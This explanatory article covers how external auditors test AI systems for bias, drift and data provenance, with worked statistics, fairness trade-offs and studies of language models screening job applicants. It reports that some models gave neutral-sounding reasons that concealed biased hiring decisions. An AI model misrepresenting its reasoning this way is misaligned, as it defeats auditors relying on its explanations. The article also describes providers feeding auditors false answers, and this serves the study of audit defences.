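# Auditing AI systems for bias, model drift and data-governance failures: what evidence an external auditor can collect

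## What an external audit has to show, and the access it depends on

An audit of an AI system tests a stated claim about the system against a stated criterion, using evidence that others can check. The word comes from accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's books and reports whether they follow the accounting rules. Definitions of an AI audit are similar. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a systematic evaluation against criteria fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that the evaluation should be independent and based on evidence. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes the idea of evaluating the "core claims, expectations, or standards pertaining to an AI system" from a recent MIT Press book.

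An external auditor is a person or body outside the organisation that built or uses the system. The auditee is the organisation being examined. Its staff may run the same measurements as an outsider, but they have a stake in the outcome. Verma and colleagues also note that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside the organisation.

Exploratory research differs from an audit because it has no claim to test. If a researcher feeds a model a thousand CVs to see what turns up and publishes the most striking of forty comparisons, that result is a lead for an audit and not yet a finding. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish audits from risk assessments. An audit has to end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment can end in an open list of worries. They also would not call investigations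 by outsiders without formal access audits. That seems too strict, because a journalist who tests a stated claim against a stated criterion is reasoning in the same way as an auditor, with less material.

### Three claims about one hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each from 0 to 100. An employer uses it to fill warehouse jobs and invites everyone who scores 70 or more to an interview. The vendor claims that the tool does not disadvantage women, that it is as accurate as when it launched two years ago, and that its training data consists of 200,000 past applications, which client companies supplied with the applicants' consent.

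The claim that a hiring tool "does not disadvantage women" can't be tested until someone picks a measure and a threshold, and that choice can decide the result. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial information, uses customer satisfaction as an example. One evaluator might count complaints resolved, another might count repeat purchases, and the two could disagree about the same company. Once the measure is chosen, an auditor would ideally have a record of every application over a stated period, with the applicant's sex, the score and the employer's decision, and be able to submit test applications of their own design to the live tool. An outsider usually gets only a summary figure from the vendor, or the chance to submit a few applications as any candidate could. Sometimes even the employer's records don't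 include applicants' sex, because nobody asked for it.

The claim about accuracy compares the system's performance on two dates. An ideal auditor would have the test results from launch, a log of every change since, and outcome labels, which record what turned out to be true of each case after the prediction. In this example, the labels would record whether the people hired did the job well. Even this auditor would have no labels for the applicants the employer rejected, because nobody saw them work. An outsider usually has one accuracy figure from a brochure and no labels.

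Accuracy can fall for several reasons, and auditors keep them apart because they call for different evidence:

- Model change is an alteration of the model or its settings, announced or not. The vendor retrains the tool in March, and an application that scored 72 in February now scores 66.
- Input drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives. A supermarket nearby closes, and half the applicants are now former cashiers, of whom the tool saw few in training.
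- Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. The warehouse installs robots, so years of lifting experience, once a good sign, no longer predict who will do well.

An auditor who resubmits the same fifty applications every month has a fair chance of noticing a change to the model. This test can't detect either kind of drift, because drift doesn't change the model's answers to those applications.

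The claim about training data concerns provenance, meaning where the data came from, under what terms, and what the developer did to it. For example, a logistics firm might have supplied one application in 2019 under a contract allowing its use for training, and the vendor might then have deleted the name and address. To confirm the claim for all 200,000 applications, an auditor would need the dataset, the contracts and consent forms, the processing logs, and proof that the deployed model was trained on this dataset and no other. An outsider usually finds only a paragraph on the vendor's website, and the vendor may not have much more. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documenting training data as time-consuming and optional, so a company with an honest claim may still be unable to prove it.

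The evidence in this example is also split between the employer, which holds the hiring decisions and performance reviews, and the vendor, which holds the model and training data. Diakopoulos points out that an auditor may need access to several organisations to audit one system. An auditor invited by the employer has no automatic right to anything the vendor holds.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

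The most common measure for the claim about women is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances or approves. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the system advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

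That figure matters because of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The rule appears in federal guidelines on employee selection from 1978. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. The hiring tool's ratio is exactly four-fifths, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman.

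Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If the tool advanced 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women, the ratio would again be 0.8, but the difference would be only one person. Agencies also look first at the whole selection process and usually do not pursue a single component when the whole process shows no adverse impact. An auditor who tests only the scoring tool could therefore report a low ratio even when the agencies would not pursue the case.

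The commission plans to withdraw these guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, while leaving other agencies free to keep applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio with or without the guidelines, but they cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the tool passes unless the criterion includes a threshold.

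### What an auditor can get to see

An external auditor starts with published documents, such as a technical description, a privacy notice or the summary of an earlier audit, because anyone can read them. They show what the auditee claims, which the auditor has to know before testing anything. They are weak evidence that the claims are true, because they are the auditee's own account.

With query access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. The outputs come from the trained model itself, and the auditor can test cases that have not yet come up, such as an applicant returning after ten years away from work. Cen and Alur argue that any meaningful audit needs at least this much access, but researchers disagree about how often it is enough.

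Decision records are stored inputs, scores and decisions from a system's real use. An auditor can learn from them who actually applied and what the employer did with the scores, which queries cannot reveal. A tool can give identical scores to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and still advance women at a lower rate, if the women who apply to this warehouse less often have some trait that the tool rewards. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, relies mainly on such records. However, the records cover only past use, and the auditee often extracts them.

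With the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code around them, an auditor can run the model independently and inspect its internal steps. This access can also be partial, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. An auditor can answer some questions from the code without the weights. When the social network X published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. An auditor who has information about the training procedure can también spot a bad design choice early. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 one of Facebook's ranking objectives counted an emoji reaction as five likes, which amplified emotional content, and that the public learned of the resulting problems only in 2021, from a whistleblower. But models with the same structure can behave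 very differently, so an auditor could not tell from the code or the training information alone how the hiring tool scores women.

An auditor with access to the training data can see which groups are scarce or missing. The auditor cannot draw conclusions about the finished tool from the data alone, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the other choices made in training, a problem known as model multiplicity. Checking the provenance claim also requires paperwork, such as contracts, that the dataset does not include.

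The last kind of access is to staff. Lam and colleagues have auditors interview employees and watch them repeat a calculation, to check that a figure in the file comes from the procedure the auditee described. Only staff can explain why the cut-off is 70, or whether anyone considered an alternative. Auditors also can't establish intent, which matters in much of US law, by querying the system.

This order runs roughly from the access auditees give easily to the access they guard, but each kind does not necessarily include the ones before it. An auditor with the full weights and no decision records knows less about how this employer has treated women than an auditor with only the records. Diakopoulos argues more generally that access has to match the scope of the audit.

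### Hired, official and uninvited auditors

How much of this an auditor sees depends largely on who sent them. Definitions of "external" vary. Cen and Alur use it only for auditors the auditee hires and call regulators and journalists "third-party", whereas Verma and colleagues call all of them external, which is simpler.

A hired auditor can demand whatever access the contract grants, which may include extensive staff time and internal files, and can press for it by refusing to sign off on the audit. The weakness of this arrangement is that the auditee pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues, who work with BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, list possible safeguards: a ban on selling the same client other services, legal liability for false assurance, or having a government choose the auditor. They also observe that most audits in the industry produce no public result, often because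 of confidentiality agreements. Some laws require auditees to hire an auditor, as the EU's Digital Services Act does every year for the largest online platforms.

The IAASB notes that legislation often gives public audit bodies the right to the information they need. The EU's AI Act also provides for "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to examine the technical documentation and development procedures of some high-risk systems. The law can also limit access. Under the EU's data protection law, measures that involve personal data must be necessary and proportionate. Cen and Alur cite a California privacy statute that lets businesses withhold trade secrets from their risk assessments.

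Uninvited auditors, mostly journalists, academics and non-profits, generally have no right to demand information. They work from published documents, queries that any member of the public can send, and data that users volunteer. The Digital Services Act is a partial exception because it gives researchers a way to obtain some platform data. Uninvited auditors do have an advantage over other auditors, because an auditee cannot prepare for a test it does not know about.

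### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is how much confidence an audit conclusion justifies in a stated claim. Financial auditors recognise two levels. The IAASB defines both by the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material error (one big enough to matter to the people relying on the information).

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states that the vendor's impact ratios are, in all material respects, correct under the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that, based on that work, nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the ratios are materially wrong. In practice, an auditor giving limited assurance relies more on questioning staff and looking for unusual trends, examines fewer items, and may use quarterly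 totals instead of monthly ones. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable, so the report has to describe what the auditor did. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

The IAASB allows a separate conclusion for each part of an engagement, so one report on the hiring tool could give reasonable assurance on the impact ratio, limited assurance on accuracy, and no conclusion on provenance. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion ("except for" the part in doubt), issue a disclaimer that declines to give one, or withdraw. If the auditor has found a material error, the report must describe it, even if the rest of the evidence is incomplete.

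A finding of fault needs less evidence than a clean opinion. An auditor can disprove the vendor's provenance claim by finding one application in the training set from a company that never agreed to supply it. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to account for all 200,000 applications and have grounds for believing that there was no other dataset. This is partly why auditors under the standard must ask the auditee to state in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. An uninvited auditor has little hope of getting that statement. The difference is smaller for claims about rates, because either finding needs a decent sample. Even then, if the vendor makes its claim for every client, bad figures from one employer are enough to refute it, but confirming it requires evidence about the other employers too.

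Cen and Alur describe the same asymmetry in statistical terms. If the auditor starts by presuming that a system complies, strong evidence can overturn the presumption but no test result can confirm it, and the auditee has an incentive to hand over as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive, because the auditee then needs the evidence. The US selection guidelines already contain a similar rule. EEOC allows enforcement agencies to infer adverse impact from missing records if an employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer people from a group than the relevant labour market would suggest.

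## What a limited sample can prove about fairness

In the hiring example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 100 men and 100 women from the same town would give a slightly different ratio, even if the tool stayed the same. An auditor therefore has to work out how large a gap could come from who happened to apply, and how many applicants are needed to tell whether the tool itself produces a gap.

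### How many people a comparison needs

The standard check is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 0.45, the standard error is about 0.07, and z is about 1.4. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a tool with equal underlying rates would produce such a value only 5% of the time. Such a tool would produce a gap at least as large as the example's about 16% of the time, so the result is not significant. With the same percentages from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, z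 would be about 4.5 and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

US discrimination law gives such tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). The rule's standing is also in doubt because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act.

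A test can also miss a real gap. Its power is the probability that it detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists, and auditors often plan for 80%. The number of people they need in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. For rates of 10% and 8%, it gives 7.85 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,210. The impact ratio is 0.8 both times, but the second gap is only two percentage points wide, and the formula squares the gap. An employer that rejects most applicants therefore needs far more data to check the same ratio. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) turns the formula round and proposes the required sample as a measure of bias, on the reasoning that a gap is larger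 if fewer people are enough to reveal it.

If the employer hands over every application from last year, the selection rates for that year are exact. A statistical test then addresses the wider claim that the tool would show a similar gap among similar future applicants. The tool usually adds no randomness, because it gives the same application the same score each time.

More elaborate audits can go wrong on this last point. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines regressions that compare insurance prices between areas after allowing for risk. The textbook formulas treat whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise, although a pricing algorithm quotes the same driver the same price every time. The paper reanalyses quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. One test checks whether a rating factor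 stands in for race by measuring how much the factor's weight changes once the regression includes the area's racial make-up. With the usual formula, the test flagged none of the insurers, and with the corrected formula it flagged 16. The quotes were for a single driver profile and the race data described zip codes, so the results illustrate the method and don't support a verdict on any insurer, but they do show that the choice of formula can change an audit's conclusion.

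### Small groups and intersections

The figure of 385 assumes two groups of equal size. If one group makes up 4% of applicants and the auditor compares it with the other 96%, the auditor knows the larger group's rate almost exactly and needs only about 197 members of the smaller group to tell 40% from 50%. To include that many, the sample needs about 4,900 applicants. To tell 8% from 10%, it needs about 38,000 applicants.

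Few employers have that many. One with 1,000 applicants a year would have 40 from this group, and an audit of that year would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a drop in the group's selection rate from 50% to 40%. The rate would have to fall to about 29%, an impact ratio of roughly 0.6, for the chance to reach 80%.

Checking for bias by both race and sex divides the sample further. If half of the group are women, they make up 2% of applicants, and the auditor needs nearly 10,000 applications to detect the same drop for them, or more if some applicants left the question about race blank. Subgroups can be small in medical data too. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, divided patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

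If a group is too small, no result for it can be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this minimum size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can show that it is at a disadvantage. If each person has a 90% chance of rejection, 35 rejections in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time. Smaller groups can be enough when rejection is rarer. With an overall rejection rate of 30%, six rejections in a group of ten are enough.

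The z-test's approximations also become unreliable for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates them with the observed counts, and reports the range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. They tried it on records from COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. They split the data at random 20 times, then trained and audited a model on each split. For one small group, a fixed threshold of ten percentage points indicated a violation in about half the splits, while the Bayesian test found no significant gap in any. The range depends somewhat on the starting assumption, and no method can add the data that a small group lacks. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when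 the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

### Testing whether the ratio exceeds 0.8

An auditor who finds no significant difference has not shown that the tool passes the four-fifths rule. With 100 people in each group, the z-test would miss a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% about 70% of the time.

To test the claim itself, the auditor presumes that the ratio is 0.8 or lower and reports a pass only if the data rule that out. This is a statistical form of the presumption of non-compliance that Cen and Alur describe. Huang and Hooker recommend a version called equivalence testing, which comes from drug regulation, where companies use it to show that two medicines have the same effect.

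Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, so the ratio is 0.96. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)], or 0.144 here. The auditor uses this to calculate a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% at each end. Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.22. Because it includes values below 0.8, the auditor can't report a pass, even though the two rates are almost equal. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same percentages, the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.03 and the tool passes.

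The number of people required depends on how close the ratio of the two groups' true rates is to the pass threshold. If both true rates are 50%, about 250 people per group give an 80% chance of a pass. If they are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9, the same chance requires about 990 people per group.

Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass if the whole interval lies within the permitted range, fail if it all lies outside, and "insufficient information" if it straddles the boundary. The third verdict may be common. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) measured gaps between groups against a limit of 0.05, and the interval contained the limit for 17 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts. Running the same models under different numerical settings changed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. An auditor forced to choose between pass and fail would have been guessing in some of those 17 cases.

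*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved. The auditor can collect more data, merge small groups, or use other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply it. Merging groups may hide a gap that affects only one of them, because their results are averaged.

### Testing many groups at once

Auditors usually make more than one comparison. If a tool is fair to everyone and an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

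The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but telling 50% from 40% then requires a sample of about 650 per group instead of about 385.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags. It uses each group's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With ten tests and a limit of 5%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that group and every group before it.

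Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.041, and the other five are all above 0.05. The fourth meets its threshold of 0.020 and no later one does, so the auditor flags the first four groups. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its threshold of 0.015. Without any correction the auditor would have flagged five groups, and with the Bonferroni correction only one.

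An auditor who limits false flags to 5% still can't tell which flags are false, and has no assurance about the groups that weren't flagged. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) therefore uses separate methods for flagging and certifying groups. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants across 58 groups formed from race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool rated high-risk) was more than five percentage points above the average, and allowed 10% of flags to be false. To certify groups, they use a stricter method whose bounds hold for all the groups together with 95% confidence. They reason that wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one. That seems right for an external audit, because a certificate usually ends the investigation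 of a group, while a flag leads to a closer look.

An auditor who tests intersections of groups also needs to know what gap to expect. Suppose a model takes five points off women's scores and five off those of a minority. Women in the minority lose ten, more than either penalty alone, although the model applies no extra penalty to the combination. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports that many audits of language models would count this as intersectional bias. On synthetic data, that criterion flagged an average of 66 false subgroups per dataset, while a method that first adds up the separate effects flagged 0.09. An auditor checking for adverse impact should still report the gap, because minority women are ten points worse off whether it comes from the two separate penalties or from an extra one on the combination.

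These corrections don't help if the auditor tries forty comparisons and reports only three. Huang and Hooker say auditors should choose the groups, measures and thresholds before they look at the data.

### Why an audit has to name its measure

More data can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. The best-known case is again COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, and both claims were correct.

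Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her result uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who truly have the property that the system predicts.
- Precision is the share of people with a positive prediction who have the property.
- The miss rate is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to identify.
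- The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly predicts to have it.

These quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates and the system has the same precision and miss rate for both, its false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

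The hiring tool can show the same thing. Suppose 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B would do the job well, and the tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both groups.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Suitable and invited | 350 | 210 |
| Unsuitable but invited | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
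| Miss rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

Invited applicants are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of being invited whichever group they belong to. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be invited as one from group B, and the impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. The vendor and a critic could each publish a true figure from this table and reach opposite conclusions about fairness.

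*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express probabilities. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the property being predicted. The second is that people with the property have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without it do too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

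Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of members who have the property, and y the average score of members who don't. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score is never wrong.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) set out a proof that when base rates differ, any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning of scores conflict unless the scores are perfect or useless. They also prove that passing any finite list of such criteria leaves room for a difference that none of them measures.

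In practice the conflict can be milder. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models satisfied several conflicting measures to within small gaps. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In the table above, the auditor would have to tolerate a gap of 17 percentage points in false positive rates.

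Even a single measure needs a stated cut-off. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) studied ten hiring models that scored about 77,000 candidates from 0 to 100. They calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity, once at the company's real cut-off of 50 and once at the median score. In 4 of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, a group's ratio fell below 0.8 at one cut-off but not at the other.

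An audit conclusion therefore has to state the measure, the cut-off and the tolerance, and preferably the reason for choosing them. An auditor can calculate selection rates without outcome labels, which is part of their appeal to regulators. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends comparing base rates before relying on selection rates, but that comparison requires outcome labels.

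### What a set of answers proves about later use

The calculations so far assume that the auditor tests the same system that will be used on people. If that holds and the test cases are a random sample, a few hundred results can estimate selection rates well, however many people the system is later used to assess. But those results don't show how a different model would behave, and the vendor might use one later, for instance after ordinary retraining. Two models can give the same results on all 200 test applications and different results on most others.

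Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. In their setting, an auditor sees the decisions for B people from a fixed list. A later model must give the same answers for those people and may give any answer for the rest. In the worst case, the gap in selection rates can grow by at least

(N − B) ÷ s

where s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other.

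For 1,000 men and 1,000 women with selection rates of 50% and 40%, N is 500 + 400 = 900. After 200 queries, the gap could still grow by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, even if the auditor picked the 200 most useful people to ask about. If the sample must also be balanced between the sexes and reflect the current gap to within 0.05, the possible growth rises to about 0.79, because some queries then go to people whose answers restrict the later model less.

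This worst case assumes a model that can give any pattern of answers, and real models are more constrained. Verma, Manisha and Gujar also ran experiments with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and with small neural networks. The gaps grew much less than the formula allows. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap could grow only a little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. How much a query-based certificate proves therefore depends on the kind of model the auditee uses, which an auditor with only query access may not know. It also depends on evidence that the certified model is still in use.

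Auditing from a sample also assumes that the auditor receives the same answers as real users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol to make false answers easier to detect. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, so any later change would be detectable. The auditor then retrieves a random subset by private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes some verification cases, for which it already knows the real system's answer from another source, such as the public version of the service.

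The researchers calculated the chance of detecting a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. For COMPAS data divided by race, with 50 verification cases, the chance rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% under the protocol. For a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller language group made up 8%, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. In the COMPAS calculation, the number of false answers rises fourfold, from 39 to 156, but the candidate set is twice the size of the audit set. Detection depends on the share of false answers, which only doubles. Even that doubling assumes that a provider who can't see the audit set would correct the whole gap to be safe. The theorem gives a margin that is enough to pass, but doesn't prove that a smaller one would fail. The figures also assume that the provider fails to recognise a verification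 case 80% of the time.

The protocol needs a regulator that can impose it, a candidate set that resembles real use, and independently verified answers. An uninvited auditor could perhaps collect the answers but cannot secure the other two.

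## Tests with matched and invented inputs

Two groups' selection rates can differ for reasons other than chance or the tool. Men and women who apply for a warehouse job may differ in experience or in the hours they can work, and a larger sample does not remove those differences. An auditor who can query the tool can remove them by submitting invented applications that match in everything except the applicant's sex.

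### How a paired test works

The auditor starts with a plausible application and makes a copy that differs only in the signal of group membership. For the claim about women, the signal could be a first name, with Daniel Price in one version and Claire Price in the other. The auditor does this for several hundred applications of varying quality, submits all the versions in random order, and compares the decisions within each pair. If all the men's versions went in first and the vendor retrained the tool halfway through, the effect of retraining would look like a difference between the sexes.

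Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs. The tool invites both candidates in 230 of them, neither in 230, only the man in 28 and only the woman in 12. The first 460 pairs say nothing about a gap. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired decisions, uses only the 40 pairs with different outcomes:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favoured each side. The result is 15² ÷ 40, or 5.6, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The selection rates are 51.6% and 48.4%. With 500 unrelated men and 500 unrelated women, the same rates would give a z of about 1.0, far from significant. Matching removes the variation between applicants, so the test can detect a much smaller effect. The impact ratio is 0.94, so a tool can respond to a name and still pass the four-fifths rule.

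Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor submits each version several times to learn how much its answers vary. It is easy to misjudge whether differences between groups exceed this variation. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested names from six groups and at first compared the spread across all six with the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity. But even if the groups don't differ, the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two.

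A pair also can't show which version the model treats unusually. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore added a control résumé without a name. It reports that some models scored named candidates lower than the control and others scored them higher.

### Correspondence studies of employers

Social scientists developed the method to test people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than résumés with distinctively Black names.

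In a much larger study published in 2022, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each job, so one company could receive up to 1,000.

Employers contacted 24% of these applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between companies. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that kept the expected share of false accusations to 5% or less. There was no significant average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools several employers, or several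 models, can miss biases that cancel out.

Kline and colleagues say such results could help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but they are less sure that the statistics alone would be enough to win a discrimination case.

### Language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

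The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1 percentage points, about the same as among the employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. After a correction for the number of models, seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between model generations, but one old model is weak evidence for that, and they did not test what caused the change.

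*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found an advantage for women in a Japanese experiment. Five models scored female names 0.16 points higher on average across 2,976 pairs, although the gap was not significant for one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps when the hiring task was more realistic. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Later prompts kept that instruction but added details about a real company, such as text from Meta's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions,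 so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

Two later studies don't fit this pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded gaps much above half a point.

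In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, with each model playing two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. All ten combinations of model and role gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

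### Why the experiments disagree

The task may be part of the explanation. A DeepSeek model invited women to interview more often than men, by 2.1 points, in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, while a DeepSeek model gave men higher salaries in the one by Keita and colleagues. The experiments may have used different versions, but a single model could well favour women for interviews and men for pay. An auditor who tests only one of these decisions has no evidence about the other.

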